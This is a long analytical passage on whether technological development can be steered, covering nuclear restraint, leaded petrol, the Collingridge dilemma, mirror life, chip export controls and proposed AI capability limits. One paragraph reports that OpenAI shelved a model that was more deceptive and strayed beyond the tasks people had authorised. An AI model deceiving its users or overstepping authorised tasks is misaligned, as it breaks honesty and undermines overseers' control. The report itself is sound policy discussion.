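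States also gave up particular forms of nuclear weapon. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. These cases fit the substitutes argument well, since ordinary hydrogen bombs were already destructive enough to take the place of these weapons.

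### Nuclear power

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, compares how different countries have treated nuclear power. France began a huge building programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without public or parliamentary debate, and eventually got about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and shut the last in April 2023.

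The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun after 1978, the first to be finished were two in Georgia begun in 2013.

Whether coal and gas were good substitutes for nuclear power depends on whether we count deaths as well as money. AI Impacts estimates that if looser regulation made reactors cheap, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save about 16 billion dollars a year, while moving it from gas would save almost nothing. Generating that much electricity would cause about 20 deaths a year with nuclear power, 2,000 with gas and 20,000 with coal, mostly through air pollution. Barnett and colleagues are therefore roughly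 right that coal and gas were good substitutes on price, but wrong once deaths are counted. Holding back nuclear power was easy partly because the people who breathed the polluted air were not the ones choosing power stations.

Limiting the use of a technology can also stop it from improving. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity initially cut construction costs by a roughly constant fraction. From around 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants. Engineers therefore had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which is partly why nuclear power then looked uncompetitive.

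### Cloning, geoengineering and challenge trials

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since outlawed cloning to produce a child, as Britain did in 2001. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, although Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

As Barnett and colleagues argue, one generation is a short test of restraint on human cloning, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. Fertility treatment gives most couples what they want, and the failure rate in animals would deter almost any doctor. Few people have therefore been tempted to clone a child, so the case shows little about how well people can resist temptation.

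Geoengineering is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues. The best-known proposal is to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which could cool the planet within months, faster than any other method. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and the cost at 1 to 10 billion. Yet most climate scientists avoided the subject for decades. In 2006 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay calling for research, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments still met resistance. A Harvard team cancelled a balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after objections from Sámi and environmental groups, and gave up the project in 2024.

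AI Impacts observes that the opposition to geoengineering is partly circular. Critics object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but researchers lack the evidence because critics have blocked even small experiments. The group isn't surprised that no country has used geoengineering yet, since warming has so far done fairly little damage and countries could act quickly later. The lack of research is therefore better evidence of restraint than the lack of use.

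In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not running them at between 1 and 10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to 1 million lives. That estimate is probably too high, because factories would also have had to supply the doses sooner. Researchers in London first deliberately infected volunteers with the Covid virus in early 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

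The obstacle was mostly institutional. Since 1974, American law has required ethics boards to approve research of this kind. A board takes the blame if it approves a trial that harms someone, but not if people die because it refused one. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so such trials were not taboo in general.

According to AI Impacts, one large reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is often unclear who could have captured the value. Pfizer and Moderna could have sold their vaccines almost as well a month or two later. A country that used geoengineering to cool the planet would also cool it for its rivals. This suggests a better version of the substitutes argument, which depends on whether one company or state can quickly gain an advantage over others, not on whether the technology is unique. The revised argument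 explains the geoengineering case, which is hard to explain with the original. It also implies that people can forgo technologies of enormous value to humanity if nobody in particular profits from them.

### How many technologies people have given up

Maas has compiled the longest list of cases of technological restraint, with about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. They include weapons, French hovertrains and OGAS, a proposed Soviet computer network. Some are delays rather than refusals. For example, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

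Verfassungsblog argues that historians undercount restraint. People remember a new weapon, while one that nobody built ends up as a footnote, and observers later assume it would never have worked. This is plausible, but the list also overcounts restraint, since engineers often drop projects simply because they are too expensive. Maas also attributes petrol cars' victory over electric ones to their more masculine image, but the evidence on power supplies and batteries explains it better.

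AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searched for cases that looked like restraint, by brainstorming and asking other people. Neither collection can therefore show how often restraint succeeds. To find out, researchers would need to list technologies that some people wanted to stop, without knowing the outcomes, and then count how many went ahead.

The cases suggest that restraint is easier under some conditions. Verfassungsblog mentions long projects with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion to the technology. It finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI.

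### Petrov, solar panels and the determinists' answer

Ilija Lichkovski, replying to Barnett and colleagues, argues that they treat influence as if it were spread evenly over people and moments, when a few matter far more than the rest. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm and did not report an attack. Lichkovski thinks advanced civilisation would probably have ended if Petrov had followed protocol. He also argues that many such moments, across many technologies, make histories diverge rather than converge.

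The first claim is too strong, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order retaliation. Even a small chance of that would have mattered enormously, but retaliation would have affected whether technological development continued at all, which Bostrom's conjecture leaves open. The second claim is more relevant to the order of inventions. Dafoe's answer to it is that if one country takes an unusual path, its rivals can take the usual one and force it to catch up. This correction works only while there are several rivals, so it cannot undo an accident that affects them all.

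Drago replies to the substitutes argument itself. He points out that Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear almost as soon as their prerequisites exist, and later claim only that people cannot forgo those with a decisive advantage. He then uses their energy example against them, noting that coal and oil once had no good substitute, so governments paid for renewable energy before it could compete, and it became competitive. He overstates the result by putting renewables at close to half of electricity production, when their share in 2024 was about a third. But his argument holds, because people made the substitute on purpose.

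The history of CFCs supports him. Chemical companies had largely stopped looking for alternatives by the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search a few years later as governments negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol. If restraint depends on having a substitute, people who want restraint can start by funding the development of one, an approach close to differential technological development.

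Determinists can answer that restraint tends to end when competition resumes. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced one in 2018 and reported a long test flight in 2025. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme. Nuclear power may be returning too. Even *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End* (Heinberg, 2026) reports growing public support and a search for alternatives to oil after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. But a fifty-year pause matters a great deal to anyone trying to change the order of inventions, because a protective technology might arrive during it.

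### Whether belief in inevitability makes itself true

Scholars from Winner to Dotson (2015) have seen determinism as undemocratic, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it. Drago adds that the belief helps with recruiting. AI companies depend on a small number of talented people, and Mechanize ended its essay by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. He compares this to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to speed up what they think will happen anyway.

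Belief can decide the outcome only if rivals would rather all refrain than all go ahead. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build something dangerous, with these invented payoffs to the first:

| | Second company refrains | Second company builds |
|---|---|---|
| First company refrains | 3 | 0 |
| First company builds | 2 | 1 |

If the first company thinks its rival will build with probability q, refraining is worth 3(1 − q) on average and building is worth 2 − q. It should refrain if q is below one half and build if q is above it. If both companies face these payoffs, convincing them that the technology is inevitable is enough to make them build it. But if building alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the company should build regardless of what it believed about its rival. Barnett and colleagues think transformative technologies are like the second case, while their critics tend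 to assume the first.

The atomic bomb had some features of the first case. Szilard and other refugee scientists pressed for an American project because they feared a German one. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The Soviet Union had started its own project in 1942 and 1943, after its spies reported on British and American work.

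## The Collingridge dilemma

The Allies learned that Germany had no atomic bomb only when their own project was too far advanced to stop easily. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a general form of this problem. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

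Collingridge gave several reasons why control becomes costly. Other technologies adapt to the new one until they depend on it, which he called entrenchment. Competing firms or countries concentrate on improving the technology they all use and stop exploring alternatives. Experts who work for the industry defend its past choices. Large plants take years to build, so their owners discover mistakes late, when correcting them is expensive. In Arthur's model, displacing a leading technology also becomes more costly, but the model leaves out the experts and the politics.

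### Lead in petrol

Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's cases of entrenchment, and McEvoy (1979), whose thesis he supervised, compared ways of getting rid of it. Petrol that burns too suddenly makes an engine knock, which wastes power and can damage the engine. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, they knew of other additives but expected to make more money from lead. Kovarik, in *ETHYL*, reports that three grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented knocking about as well as a pint and a half of ethanol, one of the alternatives.

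Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and several workers at plants making the additive soon died of lead poisoning. At a one-day meeting in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would probably harm public health, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. After a pause, sales resumed.

Car makers then built engines that compressed the fuel more before burning it. These engines got more power from each gallon, but they knocked on ordinary petrol. Refineries relied on lead instead of buying the equipment to make better petrol without it. By 1970 removing the lead would have meant changing the refineries, the engines or both, with tens of millions of cars already on the road. Expert opinion had also settled. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Genus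 and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe this as an example of the domination of a field by a few experts, which Collingridge warned about.

The catalytic converter did much to break the deadlock. American car makers began fitting converters in the 1970s to clean up other exhaust gases, and lead ruined them, as Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains. From 1979 Herbert Needleman published studies of lead in children's milk teeth. Mike Sutton, who has written a history of the campaign against leaded petrol, reports that children in streets with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as children in leafy suburbs, and that the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests. The lead industry asked Congress to drop or delay its plans for regulation. Europe phased out leaded petrol only between 1998 and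 2005.

This history is strong evidence for the problem of power, but weaker evidence for the problem of information. Experts in 1925 knew that lead was a poison, but they could not show that the small amounts in exhaust fumes would harm people who lived near a road. The people selling it did not have to show that it was safe. Different rules on the burden of proof could have changed the outcome even if no one had known more.

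### Choosing what is easy to correct

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's proposed response. He assumed that people will always make mistakes, so instead of relying on better prediction, he advised them to choose technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. When nobody can estimate the cost of a fix in advance, he recommended the option that needs the least money up front. He also preferred many small units to a few huge ones, and several options to one.

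The total cost of a mistake is roughly the harm it does each year, multiplied by the years people take to notice and correct it, plus the cost of the remedy. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | A few large plants | Many small plants |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year if the choice is wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Years to notice | 8 | 3 |
| Years to correct | 12 | 2 |
| Cost of the remedy | 100 | 10 |
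| Total cost of a mistake | 300 | 60 |

Suppose the large plants would save 60 more than the small ones if nothing went wrong. They are then the better choice only if the chance of a mistake is below 20 per cent. Collingridge would have distrusted that last step, because he thought that people choosing a new technology usually know too little to estimate the probability of being wrong. The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that keeping decisions correctable is expensive, since somebody has to pay for monitoring and for correcting errors. In the illustration, part of that cost is the 60 in savings given up by choosing small plants.

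Some mistakes also produce results that make them hard to detect. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast comes true and nobody finds out whether saving energy would have been cheaper.

Collingridge's remedy implies that, where the order of technologies is open, people should start with whichever they can most easily abandon. Suppose two rival designs each have an independent 50 per cent chance of a serious fault that appears only in wide use, and people can withdraw one design but not the other. If they start with the irreversible design, they have a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with a faulty one. If they start with the reversible design and switch only if it proves faulty, the chance falls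 to 25 per cent. This works only if somebody maintains the second design in the meantime, which competition may prevent.

Differential technological development requires people to know which technologies are dangerous. Collingridge's rule seems to require less, since people need to know only which ones will be hard to undo, but that can also be difficult to foresee. In 1923, leaded petrol would have looked easy to reverse because the additive made up a tiny part of the fuel, drivers needed no new equipment, and ethanol was available as an alternative. It became hard to remove because car makers and refineries later adapted to it.

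### Who decides, and how blind the early stage is

Genus and Stirling think that Collingridge said too little about power. He wanted different groups to share decisions about technology, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected or how weaker groups could hold their own against companies and ministries. For example, the children who breathed the most exhaust had no say about lead in petrol. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small, reversible steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to need large, rapid ones.

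In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson argues that a technology's effects are often easier to predict at an early stage than Collingridge supposed. A new machine may emit familiar pollutants, whose effects scientists can predict. Among the environmental controversies Parson compared, the slowest and most bitter mostly involved a newly discovered way of causing harm, such as the destruction of ozone by CFCs, and it mattered less whether the technology was new.

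Parson also points to late controls that worked. Regulators allowed millions of polluting cars onto the road before requiring manufacturers to cut emissions. He cites estimates that pollution from American coal power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 but 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. He observes that opponents of regulation often win the early disputes, but as an industry grows, its damage becomes harder to deny and the remedies become cheaper. He admits that this counts as success only if the environment can recover. It also depends on how we count the people who died in the meantime.

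Poor knowledge need not prevent control either. Nobody can calculate all the ways a nuclear reactor or an airliner might fail, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that they must be safe. Engineers can therefore add many layers of protection without knowing exactly which they will need.

This evidence is a qualitative comparison of well-known cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often control succeeds at each stage. Late attempts mostly target technologies that are profitable and that people failed to control early, so they would look less effective in a simple count even if timing made no difference. Early successes, like other cases of restraint, are also easy to overlook.

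### The European Union's AI Act

Parson counts AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the term covers many different things and their harm depends heavily on how people use them. The European Union tried to regulate AI early, and in April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act whose rules depended mostly on a system's intended purpose. The proposal banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants. The maker of an ordinary chatbot would have had to do little more than make sure users knew they were talking to a machine.

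A general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything, did not fit this scheme. Ignorance only partly explains this, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. Member states' governments began adding clauses about general-purpose systems in late 2021, but the early clauses largely exempted such systems. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

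By then Europe had young companies of its own building large models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and governments had a reason to protect them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the negotiators agreed on binding rules that December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

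These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The Commission can now demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The history fits Collingridge's account, though in a mild form. The early draft left out the most important development, and by the time lawmakers corrected it, they faced opposition that had hardly existed in 2021. They could correct it fairly easily because the law was still unfinished. If they had passed it in the summer of 2022, they would have had to reopen it. They also let the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object. This is useful because better algorithms let developers do more with the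 same number of operations.

The Act mostly concerns how companies test and release models and how people use them. It bans a few applications outright, but it has little effect on which capabilities developers pursue first.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have had a chance to act much earlier on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections across a large share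 of plant and animal species.

The group included researchers who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. They thought this was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try, that funders publicly refuse to pay for it, and that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they wanted other work on mirror molecules to continue, because some of these molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

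People had seen the danger much earlier. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) quotes a passage from a 1992 letter to *Science*, according to which mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Yet Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that the EU, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The 1992 warning was correct but had little effect for three decades. The scientists who warned of the danger in 2024 supported their case with a technical report, 299 pages long according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), and many of them worked in the fields they wanted to restrict.

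The response since then has been quick but mostly voluntary. Several American funders have confirmed they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its own refusal to do so in November 2025. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. More than 125 people at a 2025 meeting, part-funded by the US National Institutes of Health, mainly discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than starting from a ban, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

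Governments and international bodies have moved more slowly. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* lists explanatory articles by the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, and a British commitment to work on identifying and reducing the risks. It also reports a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation that mirror organisms should never be created. None of these is a binding ban. Ireland writes that no group is known to be working on mirror organisms, and Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* still put the technology 10 to 30 years away in November 2026.

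Parson's framework helps explain why scientists could agree so quickly to hold back from making mirror bacteria. Most of this research depends on grants, and the researchers are few and know each other. Biologists had paused twice before, over genetic engineering in the 1970s and over experiments that made flu viruses more transmissible in the 2010s. Mirror bacteria also offer little that people cannot get in other ways, so few people lose much by holding back, as with human cloning.

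Collingridge's rule leads to the same recommendation as the scientists' forecast, because funders can reverse a refusal to pay if new evidence shows that the fears were wrong, but nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread through the soil. Waiting may also allow some protection to be developed first. Adamala and colleagues point out that researchers can study detection and immune responses without building the organism, and Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detecting mirror life may now be possible.

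Holding back will become harder as the parts become cheaper. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers noted that laboratories had already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could let more people attempt the remaining steps. Some advocates therefore want to prohibit an earlier step, building a mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles a cell's proteins. Nobody has yet built a complete one. Before a September 2026 summit in Singapore, Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* called the meeting the leading near-term opportunity to build agreement on a ban. Drug developers could use a mirror ribosome to make mirror proteins in quantity, so a ban would require giving up more than funders' promises have so far.

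## Attempts to steer AI since 2022

Banning mirror ribosomes would stop people from making mirror bacteria by denying them a prerequisite. The United States has tried something similar with AI since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. This is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to change the course of AI, and it is one of the easiest to study because satellites can photograph data centres.

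### Restricting China's supply of chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes their expansion since 2022 as uneven. In January 2025, for example, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials used to presume they would refuse a licence but now consider each case.

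Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The 20,000 or so chips that trained GPT-4 had about 100 million units in total. A company that rented the full 12 million units at one data centre would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training run, which took OpenAI 90 to 100 days.

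China's data centres give an idea of what the controls have achieved. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that it has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

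Even so, Horinger has about 13 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. If Huawei's chips were as efficient in practice as the ones in that cluster, Horinger could repeat the training run in about a week. China can therefore still reach the capabilities of 2022, but the controls limit how soon it can reach the newest ones.

A 14-fold gap in compute equals almost two years of growth if the compute behind notable models keeps growing about 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by less than that, with an average lag of seven months since 2023 and a range of 4 to 14 months. Renting chips abroad and distilling stronger models have helped Chinese developers keep up. The gap between two sites is also a poor guide to the compute used in single training runs, because companies divide their chips among many uses.

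The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But it scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, where leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

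None of these figures shows how much of the lag the controls caused, because Epoch AI's comparison starts after the controls began. The best evidence of delay comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has already missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's growing success at preventing distillation, so the chip rule is not the only cause.

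### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitutes

The usual objection to the controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips, and there is good evidence for this. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that its V4.1 Flash model was already serving substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, say the companies are working together because DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

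However, running a finished model is easier than training one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty of training on Chinese chips partly to unreliable and poorly documented software, but says developers can do it if they accept the extra cost.

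Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these changes would only about halve the overall gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up.

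China would have built some of this industry anyway, since Huawei launched its first Ascend chips before the 2022 controls. The controls seem to have brought the industry customers and software engineers more than factories. That could still have a lasting effect on the design of AI hardware. DeepSeek's published code makes Ascend chips more attractive to other developers, much as each extra user makes a technology more attractive in Arthur's model. Once those developers have adapted to Ascend, Nvidia may not win them back even if the controls end.

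For the next few years, though, delay looks like the larger effect. The delay also depends on Washington keeping to its policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The controls have probably changed when China reaches each capability, and perhaps the form of its hardware. They affect the order in which capabilities arrive much less, because a shortage of compute slows protective and dangerous uses alike. They may still help defenders by widening the gap between the best closed models and the best models that anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the downloadable models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Defenders with access to closed models can use that time to find and fix software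 flaws before attackers everywhere have equally good tools, provided that the closed models' developers keep attackers out.

### Pauses, withheld models and proposed limits

The best-known call for voluntary restraint came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. By December Google had announced Gemini Ultra, which probably took more compute to train than GPT-4. The letter drew attention to the risks, but there is little evidence that it delayed any training run.

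A company can withhold its own model without anyone else's agreement. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

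This decision had a narrow effect, because it restricted who could use a capability that OpenAI had already built. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, only weeks after its predecessor's planned release date. A company can also keep using a withheld model in its own research, so withholding it may not delay the next one. However, OpenAI said in November that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, so the effect may grow.

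On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something broader. As The Next Web reported, they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Nobody has adopted such limits yet. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss,

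where the loss is the average of −ln(p) and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5.

A limit on perplexity would have an advantage over the limits on training compute that many people have suggested. Better data and designs weaken a compute limit over time, but they usually lower perplexity too, so a perplexity limit would take them into account. We can also convert one limit into the other. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, letting the loss above the floor fall by 10 per cent would allow about three times as much compute, if developers' methods stayed the same.

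Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who helped to discover the scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit would change the form of AI development more than its speed, and capable agents might arrive earlier relative to better language models. A useful limit would have to cover several measures at once.

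Legislators have also proposed limits on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a 4 December article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent rate, the compute used to train notable models would grow about eightfold in that time.

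### Tools that assist or agents that replace

Some people accept that AI will keep improving but want developers to choose a different form of it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) that humanity should not build general-purpose AI that outperforms people, "perhaps not ever". He proposes hard limits on the compute used to train a neural network and on how fast it runs, verified by security features in the chips. Developers would keep working on narrow systems and on general ones that people can understand and control, which Aguirre thinks could provide nearly all the benefits people really want.

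Aguirre's examples of technologies that people have given up include human cloning, altering inherited genes and advanced biological weapons. The last two are weak precedents, because a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons. Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that training a capable model can take far less compute if developers start from an existing one. This is a bigger problem now than it was in 2024, because people can download models such as Kimi K3 and train them further.

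Barnett and colleagues call the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a "false choice". They agree that AI will mostly assist people at first, because its abilities are limited, but they expect full replacements to prevail later. They also expect any country that rejects AI to fall far behind. In their view, people can only decide whether to speed up the change or wait for others to bring it about.

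Drago gives two reasons for thinking that developers can favour assistive tools. First, few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so their choices about where to work matter. He cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one researcher. Second, workers who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive. These workers outnumber the companies buying automation, so the makers of assistive tools could learn from their customers faster, much as solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them.

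Drago also argues for acting early, because if automation takes away enough people's incomes, they can no longer pay for the tools that would have kept them in work. He suggests AI models that learn one person's knowledge and act only for that person, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and very capable narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His company, Workshop Labs, is building the first of these, so he has a commercial interest in his argument, as Mechanize does in its own.

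An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a worker who earns 30 dollars an hour can finish a task in six minutes with an assistive tool, catching any mistakes. The task costs 3 dollars. An agent does it alone for 50 cents but sometimes makes a mistake that costs 100 dollars. The agent is cheaper only if it fails less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If a mistake costs 1,000 dollars, the limit falls to 0.25 per cent. Assistive tools can therefore remain the cheaper choice for a long time where mistakes are expensive, but their advantage shrinks each time agents become more reliable.

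Agents have improved quickly since this debate began. In 2025 Drago could describe them as stumbling. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. This supports Barnett and colleagues' prediction about the direction of change, but it does not show that the direction was unavoidable, because the leading laboratories have spent heavily on agents and nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives Drago describes.

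Keller accepts much of the determinist position but argues that how a technology arrives still matters. In Keller's view, the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent of Britain, but India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, while Canada's and Australia's came gradually. So even if agents eventually replace most workers, a society that had twenty years to prepare might fare much better than one that had five. Keller also thinks delay can do harm, since holding back self-driving cars would lead to more deaths.

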